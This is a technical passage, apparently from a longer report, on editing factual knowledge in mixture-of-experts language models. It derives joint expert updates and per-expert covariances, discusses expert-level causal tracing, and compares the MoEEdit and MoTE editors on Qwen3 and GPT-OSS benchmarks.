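Stacking turns this into a problem with one matrix and one key. Put the changes side by side in a wide matrix $\Delta = [\Delta_1 \cdots \Delta_N]$ and put the vectors $g_n k_n$ on top of each other in one long vector $\psi$. Then $\sum_n g_n\Delta_n k_n = \Delta\psi$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

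$$(\Delta\psi - r)\,\psi^\top + \lambda\Delta = 0$$

So $\Delta$ must be a column times $\psi^\top$. Trying $\Delta = c\,r\psi^\top$ leads to $c\,(\|\psi\|^2 + \lambda) = 1$. Because $\|\psi\|^2 = \sum_j g_j^2\|k_j\|^2$, cutting $\Delta$ back into its blocks gives

$$\Delta_n = \frac{r\, g_n k_n^\top}{\sum_j g_j^2\|k_j\|^2 + \lambda}$$

All the updates move the output along the same vector $r$, but they differ in size and in the key they respond to. Inactive experts have $g_n = 0$ and do not change.

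The derivation treats the weights and keys as constants, which is correct for an edit to the down-projections. The router receives $x$ before any expert runs, and $x$ depends only on earlier layers. Changing $W_n$ changes only the expert's output, so for every token in the prompt, the edited layer selects the same experts with the same weights and keys as before. Later layers receive a different input and may select other experts.

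With $\lambda = 0$, the edited layer returns $v_*$ exactly. With a positive $\lambda$, it adds only the fraction $\|\psi\|^2/(\|\psi\|^2+\lambda)$ of $r$, and router weights make this fraction smaller. For a dense MLP with a key of length one, $\lambda = 1$ adds 50% of $r$. For eight experts with equal router weights and keys of length one, $\|\psi\|^2$ is $8 \times (1/8)^2 = 0.125$, so the same $\lambda$ adds only 11%. A value of $\lambda$ copied from a dense model can therefore make the edit much too weak.

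### An example with two experts

Take two active experts with weights 0.7 and 0.3, keys of length one, and $\lambda = 0$. The denominator is $0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58$, so

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{0.7}{0.58}\,r k_1^\top = 1.207\,r k_1^\top, \qquad \Delta_2 = \frac{0.3}{0.58}\,r k_2^\top = 0.517\,r k_2^\top$$

The router multiplies each expert's output by its weight again, so the first expert supplies $0.7 \times 1.207 = 84.5\%$ of the missing output and the second supplies $0.3 \times 0.517 = 15.5\%$. The shares are proportional to the squares of the weights, so the second expert supplies much less than 30%.

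The simpler alternative is to edit only the first expert, with $\Delta_1 = r k_1^\top/0.7$. This also returns $v_*$ exactly, but the update is larger. If $r$ has length one, the update's norm is 1.43, compared with $\sqrt{1.207^2 + 0.517^2} = 1.31$ for the joint update. Editing only the second expert would require an update of norm 3.33.

The difference is only 9% because one expert dominates. With eight equally weighted experts, the joint update has a norm of 2.83, compared with 8 for a single-expert update. Real routing weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B fall between these cases and vary from token to token.

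A shared expert would supply most of the edit. If the example had one with weight 1 and a key of length one, it would supply 63% of the change, and the two routed experts would supply 31% and 6%. Because a shared expert is active for every token, its part of the edit would reach every paraphrase, but every unrelated token would also pass through the edited matrix. There seems to be no published comparison of edits to shared and routed experts.

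### When a paraphrase activates different experts

In a left-to-right model, words after the subject cannot affect its keys or the routing at its last token. But changing the text before the subject can lead the router to choose different experts.

Suppose a paraphrase activates only one of the two experts in the example, with the same weight and key as before, and an unedited expert takes the other place. The edits then deliver these shares of the intended change:

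| Edited experts active for the paraphrase | Joint edit | Edit to the first expert only |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| Only the first | 84.5% | 100% |
| Only the second | 15.5% | 0% |

On paraphrases, the joint edit delivers more of the intended change on average only if the router drops the first expert more often than the second. This is unlikely when the first expert has more than twice the second's weight. Gu and colleagues note that small disturbances mostly affect experts with low weights.

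The joint edit's effect varies less when both experts remain active but their weights change. If a paraphrase gives each a weight of 0.5, the joint edit delivers 86% of the intended change and the single-expert edit 71%. The joint edit is also safer when many experts are active. With eight equally weighted experts, dropping one removes 12.5% of the joint edit's change, which will often leave enough for the model to give the new answer. An edit to a single expert has no effect if the router drops that expert.

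Evidence on how much routing varies with context is limited. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared the experts activated for the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", in a research model with 1,024 experts per layer. Only 14 to 33% of the experts activated in either phrase were activated in both. However, "bank" has different meanings in these phrases, while a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the subject.

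Context affects the router's choice of experts partly through attention. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), suppressing one attention head in a Qwen model lowered the router's average probability for the top four experts by 54%. A measure of how highly the model ranked the right answer also fell by 29%. Forcing one particular expert to stay active brought that measure back to 85% of its original value, recovering about half of the loss.

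ROME's random prefixes can make the edit less dependent on one choice of experts. As with the gate and up branches, the code has to multiply before it averages, so it should average $\psi$ over the prefixes and count an inactive expert as zero. Suppose one prefix activates experts 1 and 2 and another activates 1 and 3, with weights 0.7 and 0.3 in both cases and the same unit key for expert 1. The averaged vector contains $0.7k_1$, $0.15k_2$ and $0.15k_3$, and the edit built on it delivers 100% of the intended change after both prefixes. If a new wording activates expert 1 and an unedited expert, the edit delivers $0.49/0.535 = 92\%$, up from 84.5% when it is built on a single wording. This is only arithmetic, but it suggests that prefixes matter at least as much here as in a dense model.

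### A covariance for each expert

The formula so far keeps the updates small but takes no account of ordinary text. ROME does that with the key covariance $C$, and in an MoE layer each expert needs its own, $C_n$. Only tokens that the router sends to expert $n$ belong in the sample, because $\Delta_n$ has no effect on any others. Each key should enter multiplied by its router weight, as it does in the layer's output. Minimizing the disturbance of each expert's tokens while still supplying $r$ gives

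$$\Delta_n = \frac{r\, g_n\,(C_n^{-1}k_n)^\top}{\sum_j g_j^2\, k_j^\top C_j^{-1}k_j}$$

With one expert of weight 1, this is the ROME update.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an expert receives on average 8/128, or about 6%, of the tokens. Its keys are also much narrower than those of a dense model, so it needs fewer of them. The table applies the sample size recommended for dense models, ten times the key width, to three MoE models:

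| Model | Average share of tokens | Key width | Keys needed per expert | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 768 | 7,680 | 122,880 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.5% | 2,880 | 28,800 | 230,400 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 14,336 | 143,360 | 573,440 |

These amounts of text are easy to process, but they were calculated as if the router spread tokens evenly. Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) found in *MoE Lens* that in DeepSeekMoE, which activates 6 of 64 routed experts, very few experts handled more than half of the routing decisions for a given kind of text. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* measured the imbalance with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every expert gets the same number of tokens and approaches 1 when a single expert gets them all. The coefficient was 0.56 in the first layer and 0.29 in the last. If other models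 share this pattern, the imbalance is worst near the early layers where editors usually work.

An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B that receives only 0.5% of the tokens would need about 1.5 million tokens to reach 7,680 keys. With 100,000 tokens it would get 500 keys, fewer than the 768 coordinates, so $C_n$ would have no inverse. An editor should count the keys for each expert and continue sampling until the least-used expert in the edit has enough.

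Undersampling does more damage here than in a dense model because the formula compares experts with one another. If ordinary text barely covers the directions in an expert's key, $k_n^\top C_n^{-1}k_n$ is very large, so that expert receives most of the edit and changes the most, even though its protection is the least reliable.

For the same reason, the scale of $C_n$ no longer cancels. Each $C_n$ should be a sum over the same body of text, so that experts that handle more of the text get more weight. In the two-expert example, suppose $C_1 = 10I$ and $C_2 = I$ because the first expert handles ten times as much ordinary text. The shares change from 84.5% and 15.5% to 35% and 65%. Dividing each sum by that expert's number of tokens would remove this effect. Moving the edit to the less-used expert protects other text, but the edit may work less well on paraphrases if the router selects that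 expert less reliably.

Using a separate covariance for each expert is an approximation. A token passes through several experts at once, and every $\Delta_n$ moves the output along $r$, so the unwanted effects of these edits can add up. A full covariance of $\psi$ would account for this, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B it would have 98,304 rows and columns and take 39 GB for one layer, compared with 0.3 GB for all 128 separate matrices.

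Gu and colleagues also use one matrix per expert, but instead of inverting it, they apply AlphaEdit's restriction on update directions to each expert separately. Undersampled experts are a problem for this method too, because it treats directions missing from the sample as safe to change. The restriction is essential for large numbers of edits. When Maksimov and colleagues removed the same kind of restriction from their method, 1,000 edits left all three of their models choosing between the old and new answers almost at random.

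### Tracing individual experts

Ordinary causal tracing can restore the output of a whole MoE layer, but that output is a sum of the experts' outputs, so the result doesn't show which expert mattered. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced single experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and Mixtral-8x7B. For each model, they collected 256 CounterFact facts whose true and false answers are single tokens. They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested the choice on the other 128.

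They added noise to the subject's embeddings, as Meng and colleagues had done, and measured the margin between the true and false answers in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. First they restored the output of one MoE layer at a time at the last token of the prompt and chose a layer where this recovered much of the margin. Then, for each expert, they subtracted its weighted contribution in the noisy run from that in the clean run and added the difference to the noisy layer output. Among experts active for at least 64 of the first 128 facts, they chose the one with the highest average recovery. As a control, they repeated the test with other active experts from the same layer.

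| Model | Layer | Recovery, whole layer | Expert | Recovery, one expert | Advantage over other active experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 44 | 0.901 | 69 | 0.463 | 0.400 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 19 | 0.457 | 6 | 0.099 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, expert 69 accounted for 51.4% of the layer's average effect, and the procedure selected the same expert in all 25 combinations of data split and activity threshold. Adding the expert's contribution from a different fact gave a recovery of −0.032, so the effect depended on the fact. Lu and colleagues also compared the expert with an active expert of similar router weight. Its advantage was 0.459 but fell to 0.188 after they scaled both contributions to the same length, which shows that part of the advantage came from the size of its contribution.

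The effects are small compared with the damage from the noise, which lowered the margin by about 5.7 logits. Restoring the whole layer recovered about 16% of that loss, and restoring expert 69 alone recovered 8%. The true answer never became the model's top prediction. Expert 69 had the largest effect of the active experts for 53 of the 115 facts where they could be ranked.

In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active one. Restoring both active experts recovered 0.461, about as much as restoring the whole layer, as expected, since the layer's output is their sum. The pair also recovered 0.303 more than randomly chosen pairs, but many random pairs include inactive experts that contribute nothing. A stricter comparison used 70 facts for which the noise had changed the active pair, and considered only experts active in at least one of the two runs. The original pair still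 recovered 0.176 more than the average alternative. The set of experts therefore matters, but no single expert stood out in this test.

### Whether to edit only one expert

Lu and colleagues traced the last token of the prompt in Qwen3, whereas ROME writes at the last token of the subject, usually in much earlier layers. Gu and colleagues, for example, edit layers 3 to 7 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen3 result is therefore not a good reason to put a ROME edit into expert 69 of layer 44. A change to the subject's state there would have only a few of the model's 48 layers left in which to reach the end of the prompt.

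Expert 69 is also used too widely to store just one fact. It was active for 116 of the 128 test facts, or 91%, while an average expert receives 6% of the tokens. An edit there would probably still work when the prompt is reworded, but it could damage many other facts. Lu and colleagues made no edits and don't claim that the expert stores the facts.

A different method suggests that recall in Qwen3-30B-A3B involves many experts. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked the same questions in up to 42 languages and looked for experts with higher router weights when the model answered correctly. Disabling an average of 16.7 experts per question made 35.5% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 4.4% for random sets of the same size. In GLM-4.5-Air, which has a shared expert, disabling an average of 20.4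 experts made 48.0% wrong, compared with 5.0% for random sets. Most of the experts they identified were specific to one question, and they were spread across the layers.

This doesn't contradict the result for expert 69, because Bandarkar and colleagues excluded the last six layers and any expert that ranked highly for many questions. Their method also works only for facts that a model knows in some languages but not others, and these may be easier to disrupt than well-known facts.

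Other studies report that one expert can nearly replace the whole active set. In DeepSeekMoE, Chaudhari and colleagues found that the top-weighted expert gave nearly the same hidden state as all six, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.95. But both states include the same residual stream, so they would be similar even if the experts' outputs were not. Engmann and colleagues removed the seven highest-weighted of OLMoE's eight active experts in single layers between 0 and 9, and the average loss rose by less than 0.083 nats. This shows that ordinary prediction depends little on any one of these layers, but it doesn't identify an expert that holds a particular fact.

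Engmann and colleagues also tested whether router weight predicts which active expert matters most for a token. They found a reliable relationship only in the last layer of OLMoE, and none in Qwen1.5-MoE or DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The expert with the highest router weight may therefore not be the one the model relies on for the old answer. Editing that expert can still work, because ROME can override an answer at a place that doesn't store it. If the keys have similar lengths, it is also the single expert that needs the smallest parameter change.

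For a first port, updating all active experts jointly is the better default because it needs the smallest total change and doesn't depend on identifying the right expert. Editing only the top-weighted expert is a useful comparison on the same facts, particularly with prompts that vary the words before the subject. If the single-expert edit generalizes as well as the joint one, the editor can change one small matrix per fact instead of eight.

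## Routing shifts and measured edit quality in mixture-of-experts models

An edit to a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer doesn't change which experts that layer selects, but it can change which experts later layers select. Two published editing methods were designed for MoE models. Gu and colleagues released MoEEdit in February 2026 and presented it at the ICLR conference that year. It restricts each expert's update to directions that ordinary text hardly uses, which also keeps later routing fairly stable. Maksimov and colleagues released MoTE in May 2026. It is about six times faster than MoEEdit but usually less accurate. Both methods work well on Qwen3-30B-A3B. On GPT-OSS-20B, their edits succeed on the original prompts but fail on more than half of the paraphrases.

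### How an edit changes later routing

The residual stream carries the edited layer's new output upward, so the next router receives $u + \delta u$ instead of $u$. Each expert's score changes by $\delta s_n = \delta u^\top e_n$, where $e_n$ is the expert's router vector. For small changes, and treating all experts as active, Gu and colleagues derive a formula for the router weights that amounts to

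$$\delta g_n \approx g_n\Big(\delta s_n - \sum_j g_j\,\delta s_j\Big)$$

An expert gains weight if its score rises by more than the weighted average change. A change in $u$ that is perpendicular to all of a router's vectors has no effect on that router. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 router vectors per layer and 2,048 numbers in its residual stream, so each router is unaffected by changes within a subspace of at least 1,920 dimensions. However, the search for $v_*$ isn't restricted to that subspace, and later layers transform the change before it reaches their routers.

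A small change can also replace one expert with another, because the router keeps only the highest-scoring experts. Suppose a router selects two of three experts, with scores of 2.0, 0.50 and 0.45. If an edit raises the third score to 0.55, the third expert replaces the second. The replaced expert had a weight of 18%, so most of the layer's output still comes from the first expert.

Gu and colleagues measure such changes with the Jaccard similarity, the number of experts selected both before and after the edit divided by the number selected at either time:

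$$\frac{|S_{before} \cap S_{after}|}{|S_{before} \cup S_{after}|}$$

In the example this is 1/3, because one expert is in both sets and three are in at least one. The measure takes no account of router weights, so replacing an expert with a weight of 18% counts as much as replacing one with 80%. Its values also depend on how many experts are active:

| Experts replaced | Overlap with 8 active (Qwen3) | Overlap with 4 active (GPT-OSS) |
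|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 45% | 14% |
| 4 | 33% | 0% |

An edit can change the answer only by changing the residual stream on the edited prompt, so some routing shift there is expected. The edit should not shift routing on unrelated prompts.

### MoEEdit's projection for each expert

MoEEdit starts from the same least-squares problem as the joint single-fact update, but includes many facts at once. It then restricts each expert's update in the same way that AlphaEdit restricts updates to dense models.

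For expert $n$, the method collects keys from a sample of ordinary text as the columns of a matrix $K_n$ and computes the eigenvectors of $K_nK_n^\top$. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is a direction that the sampled keys use heavily, and one with an eigenvalue near zero is a direction they hardly use. MoEEdit puts the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.02 into a matrix $U_n$ and builds the projection

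$$P_n = U_nU_n^\top, \qquad \Delta_n = \hat\Delta_n P_n$$

The solver's update $\hat\Delta_n$ is unconstrained, but only its projected version $\Delta_n$ enters the model. For a sampled key $k$, $P_nk$ is close to zero, so the expert's output hardly changes. If this holds for every active expert, the layer's output and the input to all later routers stay nearly the same.

This condition is stricter than necessary, because only the weighted sum of the experts' outputs has to stay the same. But requiring each expert's disturbance to be zero prevents small disturbances from adding up across experts, which can happen with separate key covariances.

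In a two-dimensional example, suppose all the sampled keys of one expert lie along $(1, 0)$ and the subject's key is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The projection removes the first coordinate and leaves $(0, 0.6)$. With a router weight of 1, the update

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(0,\ 0.6)}{0.36}$$

adds exactly the missing output $r$ for the subject and nothing for $(1, 0)$. Its norm is 1.67 times that of $r$, compared with 1 for an edit without the projection. The more a subject's key resembles ordinary keys, the larger the projected update has to be.

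### What the projection does not protect

The guarantee covers only keys that lie in the directions the sample uses. In the same example, an unrelated token with the key $(0.9, 0.3)$, which lies mostly in the protected direction, would still receive $0.6 \times 0.3/0.36 = 50\%$ of the intended change. Without the projection it would receive 90%, so the projection only partly protects this token. Suresh and Hariharan likewise describe AlphaEdit's guarantee as local to one fixed sample of preserved knowledge.

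The sample's content matters as well as its size. *Moir* tested this in dense models by replacing Wikipedia with text that the model generated itself, starting from a single random token. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the protected keys came from its own text, and 10.9% when they came from Wikipedia. The effect could be larger in an MoE model, though nobody appears to have tested this. An expert that mainly handles mathematics or code would receive few tokens from Wikipedia, so the projection would treat most of its directions as free.

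MoEEdit samples 100,000 keys. If the router spread them evenly, each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive 6,250 keys with 768 coordinates each, and each expert in GPT-OSS-20B would receive 12,500 keys with 2,880 coordinates each. A rarely used expert would receive far fewer. The scale of $K_nK_n^\top$ also matters, because edits can change only the directions whose eigenvalues fall below a fixed threshold of 0.02. If the code divides by the total number of tokens instead of the number that reached the expert, a rarely used expert will have small eigenvalues and therefore more directions open to change.

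MoEEdit's published objective also lacks AlphaEdit's penalty for disturbing the keys of facts written by earlier edits. Efficacy on Qwen3 was still 99.3% after 1,000 edits, so interference between batches was small at that scale.

Longer sequences of edits are untested in MoE models, and results from dense models give reason for caution. When Suresh and Hariharan made 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3-8B, its F1 score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, with the sharp decline beginning after about 5,000 edits.

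### Solving one expert at a time

Solving for all experts together seems to require inverting a matrix with one row for every key coordinate of every expert, or 98,304 rows in Qwen3-30B-A3B. MoEEdit avoids this with block coordinate descent. It updates one expert while holding the others fixed, moves on to the next, and repeats the cycle several times in random order. Each step inverts a matrix with only 768 rows:

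$$\hat\Delta_n = \Big(\sum_i g_{i,n}\,r_{i,n}\,\tilde k_{i,n}^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i g_{i,n}^2\,\tilde k_{i,n}\tilde k_{i,n}^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $i$ runs over the facts in the batch and $\tilde k_{i,n} = P_nk_{i,n}$ is the projected key. The vector $r_{i,n}$ is what remains of the target output for fact $i$ after subtracting the original output of every expert and the updates of all experts except $n$. The paper's definition of this vector omits the original output of expert $n$. Code that follows it literally would add that output a second time, so an implementation should subtract it when computing $r_{i,n}$.

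The earlier example with two active experts shows how the steps converge. The router weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the keys have length one, and $\lambda$ is now 0.1. The exact joint solution writes $1.03\,r$ into the first expert and $0.44\,r$ into the second. Starting with the first expert, the method gives:

| After pass | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.37 |
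| 3 | 1.05 | 0.41 |
| Exact solution | 1.03 | 0.44 |

The expert updated first initially accounts for too much of the edit, and later passes correct this. With $\lambda = 0$ there would be no correction, because the first expert's update would account for the whole edit. A low error on the edited facts therefore doesn't prove that the edit is divided among the experts as in the joint solution.

Gu and colleagues tested 2 to 20 passes and found that efficacy and generalization rose quickly and then leveled off. They judged 6 to 10 passes a good compromise. For the main results, they used 4 passes on Qwen3 and 10 on GPT-OSS.

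### MoEEdit's scores after 1,000 edits

Gu and colleagues wrote 1,000 facts into each model in 20 successive batches of 50. They edited layers 3 to 7 of Qwen3-30B-A3B but only layer 5 of GPT-OSS-20B. The comparison methods were ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a cap on the weight changes, AdaLoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights, and UnKE, an editor designed for longer, unstructured text. The CounterFact results were:

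| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Unedited | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 64.0 | 41.4 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Capped fine-tuning | 82.4 | 22.8 | 71.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AdaLoRA | 51.9 | 49.8 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UnKE | 89.3 | 82.9 | 48.2 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoEEdit | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 | 90.8 |
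| GPT-OSS-20B | Unedited | 11.8 | 14.7 | 84.5 | 18.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Fine-tuning | 83.4 | 58.4 | 55.7 | 63.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Capped fine-tuning | 73.8 | 43.1 | 59.8 | 56.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdaLoRA | 62.4 | 55.0 | 43.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | UnKE | 78.0 | 44.4 | 73.9 | 61.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoEEdit | 95.9 | 44.1 | 81.1 | 66.0 |

The last column is the harmonic mean of the three component scores, calculated for this report. Gu and colleagues report the arithmetic mean, which they call "utility". On GPT-OSS, using the harmonic mean instead of utility lowers MoEEdit's score from 73.7 to 66.0 and its lead over ordinary fine-tuning from 7.9 points to 2.3.

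On Qwen3, MoEEdit is clearly ahead under either average. Compared with the unedited model, specificity fell by 3.5 points with MoEEdit and 43 points with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might have done better at another layer, but Gu and colleagues reported it only at layer 30.

On zsRE's stricter test, MoEEdit scored 84.5 for efficacy and 78.0 for generalization on Qwen3, and 81.7 and 68.4 on GPT-OSS. These scores are lower than the CounterFact ones, but they are a better guide to what an edited model would write.

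### Does stable routing make edits better?

For the routing test, Gu and colleagues restricted all the comparison methods to layer 7, so that every edit came before the layers they measured. The table gives the average overlap in Qwen3 on 1,000 CounterFact facts that they had not edited:

| Method | Layers 11–20 | Layers 21–30 | Layers 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 16.4% | 23.8% | 26.6% |
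| Fine-tuning | 24.7% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| UnKE | 49.9% | 41.9% | 43.8% |
| Capped fine-tuning | 48.8% | 50.2% | 53.5% |
| MoEEdit without projection | 73.6% | 73.1% | 73.5% |
| MoEEdit | 87.0% | 88.6% | 90.2% |

An overlap of 88% means one of the eight experts changes in about half of cases. Without the projection, slightly more than one changes per case, on average. Fine-tuning replaces four or five of the eight. For comparison, *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports overlaps of 21 to 45% for methods that remove knowledge by training the routers as well as the experts.

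The overlap on the edited facts was almost the same as on the unedited ones, 86.6 to 89.9% for MoEEdit. A perfect projection would have kept the overlap at 100% for only the unedited facts, so the projection seems to stabilize routing mostly by limiting the size of the disturbance.

These results show that the projection reduces routing shifts, but not that the shifts cause the damage. A large change to the residual stream can alter both the routing and the answers, and Gu and colleagues published the overlap for edits without the projection but not their edit scores. The fine-tuning results can't show the cause either, because the edit scores on Qwen3 come from layer 30 and the overlaps from layer 7. An edit at layer 30 can't affect the routing in layers 11 to 29, yet specificity was only 41.4.

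A direct test would run the edited model while forcing each later layer to use the experts it selected before the edit. If the neighboring facts recovered, the routing shift was responsible for the damage to them. Lu and colleagues held the routing fixed in a similar way when they traced single experts. For a first port, the overlap between the experts selected before and after the edit takes little compute to record and is a useful warning sign alongside specificity, but it can't replace specificity.

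### How MoTE reduces the computation

MoTE uses a standard algebraic result, the Woodbury identity, to solve for all experts at once without the huge inversion. If the columns of $\Psi$ are the stacked vectors $\psi$ from the joint single-fact update, one for each of $T$ facts, and the columns of $R$ are the missing outputs, then

$$\Delta = R\Psi^\top(\Psi\Psi^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} = R\,(\Psi^\top\Psi + \lambda I)^{-1}\Psi^\top$$

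Both expressions give exactly the same update, but the first inverts a matrix with 98,304 rows in Qwen3-30B-A3B, while the second inverts a matrix with only $T$ rows, one per fact in the batch. For one fact, the second inverse is a single number and the formula becomes the earlier joint update.

Each entry of $\Psi^\top\Psi$ measures how much two facts interact:

$$\psi_i^\top\psi_j = \sum_n g_{i,n}\,g_{j,n}\,k_{i,n}^\top k_{j,n}$$

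Only experts active for both facts contribute to the sum, so two facts with no active experts in common can't interfere within that layer. The formula also works with projected keys, so anyone editing small batches can use MoEEdit's projection without its expert-by-expert solver.

MoEEdit edits the layers one at a time and collects the experts' keys again for each. MoTE solves only for the last edited layer and reuses the result in the earlier ones, dividing it by 2 for the layer below, by 3 for the next, and so on. This saves most of the time, but there is no obvious reason an update computed for one layer should work in another. Expert 5 in layer 7 is unrelated to expert 5 in layer 3, and the router may not select both for the same subject.

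To connect the layers and the experts, MoTE uses a Tucker decomposition, which describes a three-dimensional array by a small core and one matrix for each dimension. Here the array contains the down-projections of all experts in a layer. The update for expert $j$ becomes

$$\Delta_j = U_{out}\Big(\sum_a U_e[j,a]\,G_a\Big)U_{in}^\top P_j$$

MoTE computes $U_{out}$, $U_e$ and $U_{in}$ once from the original weights. The edit determines only the small matrices $G_a$, which all the experts share and combine in different proportions. $P_j$ is the same kind of projection as in MoEEdit. For the earlier layers, MoTE reuses the last layer's $G_a$, reduced as before, with each layer's own $U$ matrices.

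As a result, MoTE generally changes every expert in the layer, including those the edited fact never activates. This could help when a paraphrase activates a different expert, since that expert contains a related update. But it also exposes more unrelated tokens to the edit, which may be why MoTE's results are near random without the projection.

The choice of $U_{in}$ also affects efficacy. Maksimov and colleagues first whiten the weights, rescaling them according to the keys that real text produces. Without whitening, efficacy fell from 97.0 to 63.5 on Qwen3 and from 94.6 to 41.7 on GPT-OSS.

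### MoTE against MoEEdit

Maksimov and colleagues ran both editors on Qwen3, GPT-OSS and the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They also tested two variants that use the cross-layer shortcut without the Tucker decomposition. One solves expert by expert and the other uses the Woodbury identity. All four wrote 1,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 50:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Time (s) |
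|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoEEdit | 97.9 | 86.5 | 83.5 | 477 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Shortcut, expert by expert | 83.5 | 69.8 | 83.6 | 105 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Shortcut, Woodbury | 94.8 | 69.7 | 83.7 | 82 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoTE | 97.0 | 82.6 | 79.6 | 77 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoEEdit | 96.9 | 38.8 | 80.9 | 469 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Shortcut, expert by expert | 89.5 | 40.9 | 81.7 | 124 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Shortcut, Woodbury | 89.3 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 101 |
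| GPT-OSS-20B | MoTE | 94.6 | 37.6 | 81.9 | 89 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoEEdit | 93.4 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 717 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Shortcut, expert by expert | 82.4 | 53.8 | 81.4 | 208 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Shortcut, Woodbury | 82.3 | 54.4 | 81.3 | 121 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoTE | 89.2 | 68.4 | 75.3 | 113 |

MoTE is 5.3 to 6.4 times as fast as MoEEdit. Nearly all of the speedup comes from the shortcut and the Woodbury identity, since the variant without the Tucker decomposition takes only slightly longer. These times exclude the gradient search for $v_*$, which both methods need for every fact. If the search took one second per fact, using MoTE instead of MoEEdit would cut the total time for Qwen3 by 27%, from 1,477 to 1,077 seconds. The difference hardly matters for someone editing a single fact.

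The shortcut is a more likely cause of the unstructured variants' weaker results than the one Maksimov and colleagues give, which is that these variants treat the experts as unrelated blocks. MoEEdit also treats the experts that way, yet it has the best scores on both Qwen models, and the weak variants differ from it mainly in the shortcut. If so, the Tucker decomposition recovers part of what the shortcut loses. On the two Qwen models, the decomposition raises generalization by 13 to 14 points and lowers specificity by 4 to 6, as one might expect from an edit that reaches every expert.

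MoTE also disturbs routing more than MoEEdit does. Its overlap on unedited facts was 66 to 70% in Qwen3 and 69 to 75% in GPT-OSS, compared with 76 to 81% for MoEEdit. The two methods nevertheless had about equal specificity on GPT-OSS, which is further reason not to treat overlap as a measure of edit quality.

The MoEEdit scores in this table differ from the original ones. On Qwen3, generalization is 86.5 instead of 94.1, and specificity is 83.5 instead of 81.0. On zsRE, efficacy is 75.3 instead of 84.5. Maksimov and colleagues name a later release of the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, which could explain the change. However, their scores for the unedited model and the four older methods match Gu and colleagues' to the last digit, as do MoEEdit's routing overlaps on Qwen3, so they probably copied those numbers. On GPT-OSS, they edited layers 3 to 5 instead of layer 5 alone, and generalization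 fell from 44.1 to 38.8.

The published error margins are too small, but chance is still unlikely to explain these gaps. Both papers report efficacy figures such as 97.0 ± 0.17, where 0.17 equals the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no result, written as a fraction rather than in percentage points. For 1,000 facts, the standard error is about 0.54 percentage points, roughly three times as large. The 0.9-point difference between MoEEdit's and MoTE's efficacy on Qwen3 could therefore be due to chance, but the 7.6-point gap between the two MoEEdit generalization scores almost certainly isn't.

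On GPT-OSS, the harmonic mean is 61.9 for the rerun of MoEEdit and 60.7 for MoTE. Ordinary fine-tuning scores higher, at 63.7, but does much more damage to neighboring facts.

### Why edits to GPT-OSS generalize poorly

Neither paper explains the weak generalization on GPT-OSS, but the published results narrow the possible causes. The number of edited layers is not the main cause, since the rerun with three layers did worse than the original with one. The projection can't be the only cause, because UnKE and capped fine-tuning generalize similarly without it. Ordinary fine-tuning and AdaLoRA reached 58.4 and 55.0, but they also made the new answer more likely for many neighboring subjects, so part of their advantage comes from indiscriminate edits.

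The two datasets provide a better clue. In the original MoEEdit results, the gain on paraphrases as a share of the gain on the edited prompts was:

| Model | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35% | 75% |

GPT-OSS does especially badly on CounterFact, where a paraphrase often has an unrelated sentence before the subject. In one example from Gu and colleagues, a line of dialogue comes before "Bing Videos is owned by". Their zsRE examples contain no unrelated text. In one, the paraphrase of a question about what university Watts Humphrey attended changes only the words after his name, so the subject's keys and experts stay the same.

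So the problem in GPT-OSS may be that edits don't survive a change in the text before the subject. There are several ways this could happen:

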